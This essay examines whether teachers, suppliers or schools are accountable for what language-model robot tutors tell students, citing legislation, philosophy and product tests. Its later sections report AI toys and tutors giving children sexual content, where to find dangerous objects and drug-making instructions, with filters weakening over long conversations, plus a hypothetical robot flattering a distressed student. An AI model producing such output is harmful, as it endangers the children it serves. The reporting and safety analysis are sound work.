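# Who is accountable for what a generative robot tells a student: teachers, suppliers and schools

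## What a generative robot tutor is and who stands behind its words

A generative robot is a physical robot whose speech a large language model composes in real time. A large language model is a program that a company has trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing with words likely to come next. A student can ask a small robot with a microphone and a loudspeaker about almost anything and get a spoken answer within seconds. The wider term "AI tutor" covers any system, in a robot or on a screen, that uses a language model to teach a student in conversation.

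*Generative AI-powered social robots in education* (Tisza, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2025) traces research on classroom robots back more than two decades. In many of those studies, a person operated the robot from a distance or the robot worked alone only within narrow limits, so an adult had either prepared its lines or was choosing them live. A robot that uses a language model may tell a twelve-year-old something nobody has ever read. Accountability here means having to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences if what the robot says is false or dangerous. People disagree about whether this should fall to the teacher, the company that sold the robot or the school that bought it. Others think no machine should instruct students at all, and some would let the AI lead the class and keep adults on as guides.

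### How one answer gets made

Suppose a student asks a robot on her desk why it is hotter in summer.

The robot's software first has to turn the student's speech into text and work out when she has finished. ELLA, a home storytelling robot for four- to six-year-olds that Antony, Cao and colleagues describe in *ELLA* (2026), waits up to ten seconds for a child to start and normally treats 1.5 seconds of silence as the end of the turn. Speech recognition makes mistakes, so a robot may give a good answer to a question the student never asked. It often makes more mistakes with children than with adults. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites a preschool study with a word error rate of 18% for children and 12% for adults, though another study found almost no difference. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026)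 found markedly more errors for children in both sets of recordings. These studies used recordings of people, not conversations with robots, but a robot relies on the same kind of software and has to pick out a voice in a noisy room. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes a daycare robot in Lübeck, Germany, whose designers put "yes" and "no" buttons on its tablet for this reason.

The model receives much more than the student's question. The supplier, the company that builds the tutoring product on a language model and sells it to schools, puts hidden instructions before the question. Vonschallen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026, *Teachy Mini*) gave such instructions to Teachy Mini, a small desktop robot they developed for university students. The instructions told the robot to identify itself as an AI, invent no facts or citations, check understanding after each concept, and refer a student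 in severe personal distress to counselling. Ordinary code around the model also searched the student's words for set phrases. If she said something like "I don't understand this", the code added an instruction to rephrase in simple words with an analogy.

The configuration comes next. It consists of the instructions, rules and materials that an AI tutor receives before students use it, and here the teacher provides them. For the summer question, they might be slides on the tilt of the Earth's axis. The software searches the slides for passages that match the question and adds them to it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In the transcripts that Vonschallen and colleagues analysed, Teachy Mini tied 81.5% of its claims to a lecture slide. Without access to the slides, the same robot never gave a source.

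Then the model produces the reply, one fragment at a time, a fragment being a word or part of one. From all the text so far it computes a score *z* for every fragment in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. The usual conversion is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the supplier can often choose. Say the reply so far runs "It is hotter in summer because the Earth is", and at *T* = 1 the model gives "tilted" 80% and "closer" 20%. At *T* = 0.3 the split becomes roughly 99 to 1. A low temperature makes answers steadier, which is different from making them true. Had the model favoured "closer", the same setting would have made the mistake almost certain.

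Some products check the text before the robot speaks. In ELLA, a second model checks each live reply for unsafe content, and if it finds any, the first model has to produce another reply. A filter like that would not catch the wrong answer to the summer question, since "the Earth is closer to the sun" is false but harmless in tone. Finally, a speech synthesiser turns the text into a voice. All of this has to happen too quickly for a teacher to read and approve each sentence. An early version of ELLA took about ten seconds to respond, and children talked over it or stopped paying attention, so Antony and colleagues had it start speaking as soon as the first piece of audio was ready.

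Suppliers can also merge several of these stages. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for software developers, describes three options, which are a pipeline that the builder controls stage by stage, a single voice model, and a continuous conversation backed by a separate system that does the work. Teachy Mini ran on one of OpenAI's voice models. A supplier that picks a single model probably gives up some of the points at which its own software could stop a sentence before the student hears it. OpenAI directs builders to guardrails and human review for spoken exchanges that need safety checks or approvals, but leaves builders to decide which exchanges need them.

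### Scripts, rules and the cases in between

A person has written every line that a scripted robot says. If the robot tells a class that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer, the supplier can find the line, find out who wrote it and delete it. Earlier rule-based tutoring programs worked in much the same way. Their designers wrote a stock of hints and explanations, plus rules for choosing among them, such as which hint to show when a student made a particular mistake. But a student who asked something the designers had not thought of got no useful answer.

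The line between scripted and generative tutors is not sharp. A language model wrote ELLA's stories, but researchers read every story and prepared question before a child heard them, and only the follow-up conversation was generated on the spot. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes a screen-based tutor in which other components choose the teaching step and the language model only puts it into words. A robot could use the same design. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the model could still misstate a fact. To judge who is accountable for a particular product's words, it helps to know how much of what the student hears an adult has read first.

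### Who can change what

Four parties have a hand in the answer about summer, besides the student.

| Who | What they can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying language model | What the model has learned, what it tends to refuse | Long before the lesson, and with each new version |
| Supplier: builds and sells the robot or tutoring product | Hidden instructions, filters, voice, what the product stores, what teachers may configure | Before the sale, and with each software update |
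| School: buys and deploys it (including its district, trust or governing board) | Whether to use it at all, for which ages and subjects, with which adults present | At purchase, and whenever it reviews the decision |
| Teacher: uses it with a class | Course materials, class rules, the task, whether to interrupt | Before the lesson, and during it if close enough to hear |

Each party can change only what the party above it leaves open. The Teachy Mini researchers could write instructions for OpenAI's model but could not alter the model itself, and a teacher can configure only what the supplier allows. An earlier interview study, *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education* (Vonschallen, Oberle and colleagues, 2026), describes lecturers as the people who configure the robot and supply its course content. It also notes that developers alone often decide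 what goes into the robot's knowledge base. Students influence the robot's replies too, through what they say to it, which no adult sets in advance.

Oversight is the power and practice of setting, checking, interrupting and correcting what an AI tutor says. It can happen before a conversation, as when ELLA's researchers vetted the stories, or during one, through a filter or a teacher within earshot. It can also happen afterwards, when somebody reads the log, the stored record of what the student and the AI tutor said.

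The Teachy Mini experiment shows why the timing matters. The supervisor left the room for the thirty-minute session, and the researchers analysed a sample of transcripts later. In three conversations with the version without the special preparation, they found ten false statements in 163 robot messages. By then the learners had already heard them. In three conversations with the prepared version, they found no false statements, but the robot let five of the students' fifteen wrong answers pass when it should have corrected them more firmly. Six conversations with adults about research methods are too few to give an error rate for schools, but they show that careful preparation can help a good deal and still leave problems for a later check to find.

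### Four things "responsible" can mean

A parent who asks who is responsible for a robot's answer could be asking any of four questions.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison. She causes the deaths that follow, but nobody would punish her for them. A robot's wrong answer may also have many causes for which nobody would be punished, such as a cough that garbled the question.

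Or she may be asking whose job it was to prevent it. The same chapter calls this role responsibility and gives the example of teachers, who have a duty to provide a safe learning environment whether or not anything goes wrong.

There is also the question of who owes the student an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that a person must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an account of what he did, but he is to blame only if the account reveals a fault. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not count this as genuine moral responsibility, but it is fairly close to what parents tend to want first from a school.

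Finally, she may be asking who is liable, that is, whom a court can order to pay. The answer can differ from the answers to the questions above. Under strict liability a defendant pays however careful it was, whereas in Kiener's scheme evidence of care is an acceptable answer. A supplier could owe compensation without deserving blame, and a teacher could owe a family an honest conversation but no money.

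### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that no one can fairly be blamed for what some machines do, because people can fairly be blamed only for what they could control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating manual. The user is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A programmer who wrote every line of a program could inspect and fix it, and so was responsible for its errors. A neural network, the type of program used in language models, has no such lines. Its makers can test it from outside but cannot look up what it has learned or failed to learn. If it also keeps learning while in use, its surroundings shape it further. Matthias concludes that blaming the maker or the user would then be unjust, because neither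 can predict what it will do.

Matthias also considered the obvious remedy, a human expert who checks the machine's output. If every machine could have one, he wrote, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He was discussing cancer diagnosis in places without a pathologist, but his point also applies to a teacher with a class of thirty, who cannot check everything a robot tells each student.

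His argument only partly applies to a generative robot. It relies heavily on machines that keep learning in use, such as lifts that adapt to a building's traffic. The language model in a robot tutor usually doesn't change between versions, so a supplier can test the same model that students will use. His argument still applies in that nobody can predict the robot's answers by inspecting the model, and a student can take the conversation somewhere nobody tested.

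Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the replies to this argument into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much worry, and those that accept it and worry. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a standard reply of the first kind. A driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at that moment, but he is still answerable because he knew the risk, was free to weigh it, and chose to drive. According to the chapter, people who deploy an autonomous system are in the same position, because they can foresee the kind of accident it might cause even though they cannot foresee the particular one.

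Matthias had already rejected something close to this. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts run near their best does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help in deciding who is responsible. The two sides disagree about whether a person must foresee the particular error or only errors like it. For robot tutors, the reply to him looks stronger. Companies that sell language models know that the models sometimes produce falsehoods, and a school that buys one ought to know it too. The chapter allows that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable, but a muddled explanation of the seasons is foreseeable.

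The reply is less helpful on who should be held accountable. It treats the user as the most obvious candidate, and the driver with epilepsy alone knew the risk, made the choice and sat at the wheel. In a school those roles fall to different people. The supplier knows most about the risk, the school chose to buy the robot, the teacher switched it on, and the student talked to it. Kiener thinks this is the normal situation with AI, where too many people are responsible to hold them all to account in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary.

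### Three invented cases

How to divide that responsibility may depend on what went wrong. In the seasons case, the robot tells a twelve-year-old that summer comes when the Earth moves closer to the sun. Her teacher's slides have the right explanation, but she believes the robot, repeats the mistake in a test and loses the marks. Nobody is hurt, and there is time to correct the error if anyone notices it.

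There is no such time in the acid case. During a chemistry practical, a fourteen-year-old asks the robot on his bench how to dilute a concentrated acid, and it tells him to pour the water into the acid. The mixture can boil and spit, which is why chemists add the acid to the water. He has done it before the teacher, two benches away, turns round. This is plausible. Kiener opens his article with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa telling a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny.

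In the distress case, a fifteen-year-old revising alone with the robot says she no longer sees the point of anything. The robot tells her she is doing brilliantly and asks the next question. The supplier may well have written a rule for this moment, as Teachy Mini's developers did. But none of the students in the conversations they analysed showed even frustration, so the study does not show whether the rule works. The greater harm may be that the girl told a machine something an adult needed to hear, and the log will help her only if somebody reads it soon.

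## The view that the teacher remains accountable

In each of the three invented cases, the parents would probably ring the teacher first, and many educators and lawmakers think she is the right person to ring. On this view, a teacher who uses a generative robot with her class is accountable for what it tells them, much as she would be for a worksheet she had found online.

The seasons case suits the argument well because the teacher knows what she taught last week and that this girl seldom asks for help. She may also notice the same wrong explanation in three exercise books, and could correct it in two minutes at the start of the next lesson. An engineer at the supplier has never met the girl and would hear of the mistake only through a complaint, if at all. In the acid case, only someone in the room could shout a warning in time. Teachers have also trained for this work, and in most public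 school systems they, unlike a robot, hold a licence that they can lose for doing it badly.

Accountability also gives teachers a claim to authority, because someone who must answer for a lesson can reasonably insist on deciding what happens in it. If the supplier alone answered for the robot's words, it would probably want to set the robot's content and methods itself, since few companies accept blame for a customer's choices. This argument holds even if the teacher misses some mistakes, but only if schools give her the authority.

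### What supporters ask teachers to do

Supporters usually call the arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a teacher can direct, approve or override the AI tutor. The phrase is used for arrangements that require very different amounts of work from the teacher.

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds, argued in a January 2026 blog post that generative AI should assist professional judgment and that people who let machines make high-stakes educational decisions alone "abdicate". The post links this to the OECD's own AI principles and to guidance from UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, which puts children's rights at the centre of educational technology. It doesn't set specific tasks for teachers, such as how many conversations to listen to. It does give a good reason for wanting an adult nearby, which is that children tend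 to trust authority and will believe an AI that speaks with confidence.

In Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword* (2025), David Ross, the retired head of the Partnership for 21st Century Learning, an American education organisation, argues that teachers have "a professional obligation" to check AI-generated content regularly for fairness, inclusivity and appropriateness, and to change it by hand where necessary. He says schools should adopt a policy that requires teachers to do this, and should refuse to buy any product that doesn't give teachers overriding control of the content. He also asks administrators what their liability will be if something goes wrong and they cannot prove that a human was in the loop.

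Ross used company FAQs and teachers' comments in online forums to review what five screen-based products let teachers do. Nearly everything he lists is a way to edit text before students see it or to comment on their work afterwards. SchoolAI, a classroom chatbot product, comes closest to live control, because a teacher can step in when the AI's explanation isn't good enough. A teacher close enough to hear a speaking robot could also step in, but couldn't edit what it says beforehand, because nobody sees the sentence before the student hears it.

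Some researchers place the demand on designers instead. Riahi, Limke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Teacher-Chatbot Interaction and Affect in Block-Based Programming*, had 25 middle-school teachers try a screen-based chatbot that helps students write simple programs. They recommend that designers give teachers control over the chatbot's features and call a uniform system without such control unacceptable. It seems right to ask this of designers first, since teachers can hardly be obliged to override a robot if it gives them no way to do so.

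### Oklahoma's S.B. 1734

The Oklahoma Legislature turned the view into law with its *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), or S.B. 1734, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to the state's public school districts. The state Senate passed the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Seifried Advances Bill Setting Guardrails for AI in Schools*. In the act's findings, the legislature calls the classroom teacher's role "essential and irreplaceable". The act's stated purposes include both accountability and "educator discretion", which is the bargain that supporters of the view have in mind.

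Under the act, schools may deploy classroom AI tools only through "educator-directed" use, meaning use under the supervision and professional judgment of a teacher or other school employee. School employees remain responsible for "decisions informed by artificial intelligence", and nobody may delegate that responsibility to an AI system or a vendor. Every tool must also operate with a human in the loop, which the legislature defines as an educator or authorised employee who oversees the tool's outputs, keeps final decision-making authority over them, and reviews them "prior to use in instruction, feedback, assessment, or decision-making".

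Districts must also tell parents in writing each year which AI tools they use, who supplies them, what student data the tools collect and to what extent the district shares it. Parents can opt a child out of student-facing tools at any time without academic penalty. Before the 2027–28 school year, every district's board must adopt a policy that identifies who approves and oversees AI tools.

Read literally, the review rule would seem to bar all generative robots from Oklahoma's lessons, because nobody can review in advance what a robot will say in reply to a student. The rule would allow a scripted robot, and it would allow the stories that researchers vetted for ELLA, the storytelling robot, but not the conversation that followed them. However, the legislature did not define "review", explain when an output counts as "in use in instruction", or mention live speech. A school might argue that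 a teacher who has approved the robot's slides and instructions has reviewed enough, though a parent whose child came home with an acid burn would presumably disagree.

The state education department's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026) is less strict than the act, requiring a human in the loop "at key decision points". Teachers are to review AI-generated materials before they reach students, but the guidance also lists virtual tutoring and on-demand help for rural districts among the benefits of AI, which would make little sense if an adult had to approve every reply. In its scale for assignments that allow heavy use of AI, the student provides the oversight. The act sensibly gives that job to an educator or authorised employee, since a twelve-year-old who has to ask why it is hotter in summer is poorly equipped to spot a wrong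 answer. Guidance cannot relax a statute, so a school that relies on the looser reading takes some risk.

The rule on responsibility is no clearer. A robot's answer about acid is not obviously anybody's "decision", although the teacher's choice to put the robot on the bench might be. "School employees" could mean the teacher, the principal who approved the purchase or the technician who set the robot up. The act sets no penalty for breaking its rules, and it does not protect a teacher who followed all of them if a student was hurt anyway.

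Lawmakers elsewhere have taken other approaches. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers 71 bills on AI in classroom instruction across 27 states, including a South Carolina proposal to let parents seek court orders or damages. Idaho has enacted a law that bars AI from replacing human teachers (MultiState, 2026).

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection is that the teacher would take the blame for a machine she barely controls. The standard name for this is the moral crumple zone, from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

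One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the public story largely left out the designers who had omitted the gauge and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

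Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is closer to the position of a supervising teacher. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring the automation and had little practice at taking over from it. Elish notes that American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. No certificate covers the handover itself, so if it goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

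A supplier could put a teacher in the same position by selling its robot on condition that a teacher supervises it. The company could then describe any harm caused by what the robot told a student as a lapse in supervision. In the acid case, most parents would ask where the teacher was, and few would ask which version of the language model the supplier had installed. Supervision might also be harder for a teacher than for a pilot, who has one aircraft to watch, with instruments and alarms. A teacher might have to follow several robots talking at once by ear, and she could also miss errors because she was busy.

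Approval buttons could make this worse. Ross praises Co-Grader, a screen-based marking tool that doesn't send grades back to the class system until the teacher clicks to confirm that she has read the feedback. The button may persuade some teachers to read more carefully. But a click doesn't prove that the teacher read the feedback, and after a complaint it gives the company a record that a teacher approved the text. A robot that asked the teacher to accept responsibility at the start of each lesson would produce a similar record, though the teacher would have read even less of what it covered.

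Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also denies that every automated system creates a crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. Technicians could not tell anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry, and the press blamed the computer.

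By that reasoning, the teacher is most likely to be blamed in the acid case, where the harm is sudden and happens two benches away from her. She would probably escape most of the blame in the seasons case, because the error would be noticed slowly and her own slides were right. The distress case is harder to judge, because the girl was alone with the robot, but people might still ask why no adult was with her.

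Education research has begun to use the idea. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of work on AI safety for young people, applies it to teachers and parents who have to explain or correct systems they neither chose nor designed. One remedy it discusses is to give teachers a part in procurement and a way to challenge a system's judgments. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) examined how researchers write about generative AI in universities and found 33 statements of obligation that were impersonal or did not specify who had to act. It also warns that a policy can make educators responsible for carrying it out without giving them equivalent control over their working conditions. Oklahoma runs this risk because its department lists clear processes for overriding AI as a legal requirement, but says only that districts "may" ask vendors whether the product itself has an immediate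 override.

### When a teacher's control is real

Defenders of this view can accept Elish's argument but reply that it shows only that it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot control. They can still maintain that it is fair to hold a teacher accountable when she really controls the robot. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as control.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed an account of such control for autonomous weapons and began to extend it to self-driving cars. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may be able to push a button without knowing enough to decide whether to push it, or may control one part of a process but not the part that matters most. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

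They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and it must still respond correctly if the facts were different. They give the example of an image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was looking for snow in the background. It got the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A robot would fail in the same way if it gave the safe order for diluting acid when a student used the textbook's words, but the dangerous order when he asked hurriedly in his own words. The teacher's reason, that nobody should get hurt, applies to both questions.

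Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system built on probabilities can meet the condition if it is reliable enough for its purpose. A robot may also track some reasons better than others. Teachy Mini, for example, did not make anything up, but it let students' mistakes pass.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for it, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only part of the condition, so nobody satisfies it. A robot tutor could go wrong in the same way if the supplier's engineers leave responsibility to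 a teacher who overestimates the robot. This looks like one of the likelier failures, since everyone involved could be acting in good faith.

Supporters of the teacher's role can draw on the theory because it allows a teacher to have control without approving each of the robot's acts as it happens. The teacher might have control through careful preparation or by changing the setting. A city could, for example, give self-driving cars their own lanes if they could not cope with cyclists, and a school could likewise keep the robot off the benches during chemistry practicals.

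But neither condition singles out the teacher. Someone at the supplier or the head of the school could also satisfy the tracing condition by understanding the robot and accepting responsibility for it. So the theory can show when it would be fair to hold a teacher accountable, but not whether she is the right person. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes meaningful human control as still vague and contested in law, and notes that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

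For a teacher to meet the conditions, she would need at least four things. Oklahoma's rules provide some of them.

| What the teacher needs | Why her control depends on it | What Oklahoma provides |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse the robot or stop it | Noticing a danger is little use if she cannot act on it | The act gives educators or authorised employees final authority over outputs, but no express right to refuse a tool |
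| Knowledge of its limits | She cannot guard against errors she has no reason to expect | The act requires no training; the guidance expects teachers to take part in AI literacy training |
| Time to test it beforehand and listen during lessons | A duty to supervise does not create the hours to do it | Neither sets any time aside |
| Protection when the failure lay elsewhere | Without it, she answers for faults she could not have found | Neither offers any |

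Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot, who should check before take-off that the cockpit will let him do his duty and may be to blame if he skips the check. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and they did not do theirs, responsibility traces back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. On this account, a supplier that gives a teacher no way to try the robot with her own students' likely questions has taken on some of the responsibility.

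### What teachers say

In recent studies, teachers mostly want to keep the judgment for themselves. *A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (2026) reports on schoolteachers who built their own AI learning tools. One had stopped leaving whole tasks to the AI and now chose which steps needed a person's judgment, keeping empathy and guidance for the teacher. Another, who used to care only whether a tool worked, had begun to consider bias and suitability before adopting one. Designing the tools gave these teachers far more control than a teacher has over a robot her district bought.

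The teachers Riahi and colleagues studied thought the programming chatbot could build students' confidence and skill at writing instructions for an AI, but worried that students might learn less and think less critically. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) found that other teachers repeated a rule against direct answers in their prompts, even though they knew it was already built into their AI tutor, which suggests that they did not trust the supplier's version to work.

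Teachers who want the final say over a lesson may not agree to take the blame for something a robot said out of their hearing. The nearest evidence comes from *ClassMind* (2025), a study of AI that observes lessons and gives teachers feedback. Because that system does not instruct students, the findings apply only loosely to a robot tutor, though a robot that records children raises similar privacy worries. Privacy and data protection were the teachers' top concerns in the survey. From the survey and interviews, the researchers concluded that schools would need clear privacy expectations, consent and institutional accountability before teachers would adopt AI at all. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with holding the teacher solely accountable.

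## The view that the supplier should answer for its product

The company that sells a generative robot chooses the language model inside it, writes the hidden instructions and decides what a teacher may change. It also sells the same product to every customer, so one correction can reach all of them overnight. In the acid case, the teacher was two benches away and could at best have shouted a warning. An engineer at the supplier could have found the dangerous answer months earlier by testing the robot with a hundred differently worded questions about diluting acid, including the hurried ones a fourteen-year-old would ask.

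The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and argued that the law should generally make that party pay. This tends to be the supplier, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the robot's answer about acid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring somebody in any one school in a year, and an injury costs £50,000. The expected loss in each school is £5 a year, and no head teacher would pay for a day of testing to save £5. If 2,000 schools use the robot, the total expected loss is £10,000 a year, and two days of testing by an engineer would be well worth the money. But if the supplier expects families, schools or teachers to bear the loss, it saves money by skipping the test.

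The supplier knows that its product is talking to fourteen-year-olds in a chemistry practical, though the developer of the underlying model may not. That is a reason to hold the supplier accountable rather than the developer, even though the developer's corrections reach every product built on the model.

### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England updated on 19 January 2026, comes close to adopting this view. The standards are mainly for companies that develop educational technology and sell it to schools and colleges, though the department suggests that schools also use them when choosing products. They don't mention robots, but their list of uses includes personal tutors that answer questions, which would cover a robot tutor.

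The Department for Education accepts that companies further up the supply chain will have to meet some of the standards, but adds that "responsibility for assuring this lies with the suppliers" who work directly with schools. So a supplier cannot answer a complaint by blaming whoever trained the model. In the first version of the standards, from January 2025, the department put this responsibility on "the systems and tools" themselves, presumably by mistake, since software cannot take responsibility. At least one company in the trade, the tutoring company Third Space Learning, accepts the rule and tells schools in its *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* that responsibility sits with the supplier they deal with.

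The department expects suppliers' filters to block harmful content reliably throughout a conversation, adjust to the student's age and needs, and cope with misspellings and other languages. The filters should be built in, so that schools do not have to add their own. Suppliers should also test with a realistic range of users, including children, and test again before releasing any new version or model. Retesting matters because a supplier can replace the language model in a robot without changing how the robot looks to the teacher.

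If a student shows distress, such as by mentioning self-harm or saying that no one will help, the product should always direct her to human help and, where necessary, notify the safeguarding lead, the staff member in charge of child protection. The robot in the distress case, which praised the girl and asked the next question, would not meet this standard. It might also fail the standards on manipulation, which rule out flattery, unjustified confidence, using guilt or fear to motivate students, and designs that prolong conversations. Products should have time limits that students cannot bypass. A teacher may override a limit, but the product must record her reason. The department also has rules on logs, alerts and human-like design.

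The department sets surprisingly few requirements for the accuracy of answers. It says a product should "consistently perform as intended" and should not mislead its users, but it sets no acceptable error rate and no test of factual accuracy. Filters, including ELLA's, would miss the wrong explanation of summer. A filter that looks for forbidden topics might also miss the answer about acid, because diluting an acid is ordinary school chemistry. The department also wants tutors to begin with hints and give a full solution only after a student has made a real attempt. That is sensible for homework, but a boy holding a flask of acid needs the whole answer at once. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, and anyone selling a robot for laboratories would need one.

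The Department for Education publishes the standards as guidance. It names no penalty for ignoring them and no body that certifies products or inspects suppliers. But some of the laws it cites bind companies, including data protection law, the Equality Act and the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which require products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. A court deciding whether a supplier had been careless might also look at the standards to see what a careful supplier would have done.

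In practice suppliers can assess their own products. *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI*, by the British educational software company 2Simple, declares the product "aligned" under many headings, and under testing it cites internal tests and feedback from representative schools. The entry for mental health reads both "aligned" and "not applicable", apparently because only teachers use the tool. These claims may be accurate, but a school has only the company's word for them. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools that schools were using or considering would not yet meet the new sections. He offered no survey as evidence, and without an inspector it is hard to see who would produce one.

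### What testers got out of toys and tutors

The closest evidence on generative robots comes from tests of AI toys, which also have bodies, listen to children and answer aloud using a language model. Schools would hopefully buy better products than these, and many of the toys are made for much younger children. The adults who tested them often steered the conversation towards risky topics, so the results show what the toys can say but don't measure how often a child would hear it.

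In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported on four toys marketed for ages 3 to 12. It found that some would discuss sexually explicit subjects in depth or tell a child where to find dangerous household objects, and that their protections could break down entirely (Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025). One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy using an OpenAI model. FoloToy suspended sales. OpenAI cut the company off for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

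Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven toys the next year, and this time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. This is a strong example for people who want suppliers to answer for their products, because the company that built the bear made it much safer within a year, which no parent or teacher could have done.

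Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* reported that PIRG had found problems with the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children of three and up, in December 2025, a month after it found them with the bear. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but in 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. A panda from another company, GoLabs, did the same. Daily Voice reports that both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, which England's rule about whole conversations is meant to prevent. Alilo had as much control over its product as FoloToy, and a year's warning, but it either did not use that control or used it badly.

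Tests of tutoring products are much scarcer. ArnoldIT's *AI and Kids* (2025), a blog post about a Forbes investigation, describes SchoolGPT, a screen-based tutor from Knowunity that had served more than 31,000 students. SchoolGPT gave the journalists instructions for making a deadly illegal drug. A robot could say the same things aloud, although a long list of steps is harder to follow by ear. General chatbots have a similar weakness, and suppliers build on the same kind of model. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of conversations between ChatGPT and researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. The review found that the chatbot usually warned against risky behaviour and then gave detailed plans for it anyway.

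Model developers have mostly acted after the fact, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. PIRG also tried signing up for access to models as a toy maker might. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, and that only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under fifteen minutes. This helps to explain why England puts the duty on the supplier, since the developers may not be checking. It is also a reason to hold the developers responsible too. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, complains that some of them say their chatbots aren't for children and then leave safety to "unvetted third parties".

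Shops acted fastest. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw a plush cat advertised for "safe roleplay" after NBC News found in November 2026 that it described historical atrocities in graphic detail. In Britain, the government began investigating another toy, a talking bunny, after campaigners recorded its sexualised replies. Mortimer (2026) writes in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the campaigners had found at least 28 AI toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing.

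By early December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo and GoLabs, and was requiring sellers of AI toys to get approval first. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, quotes a campaigner who said a few had "slipped through the cracks". In nearly all these cases a consumer group, a campaign or a journalist found the fault before the supplier admitted it. A robot sold directly to schools would have no retailer to withdraw it from sale, and probably fewer journalists testing it.

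### When a spoken sentence counts as a defect

Someone who sues a company for negligence has to prove that the company was careless. Product liability is usually strict, so she has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage.

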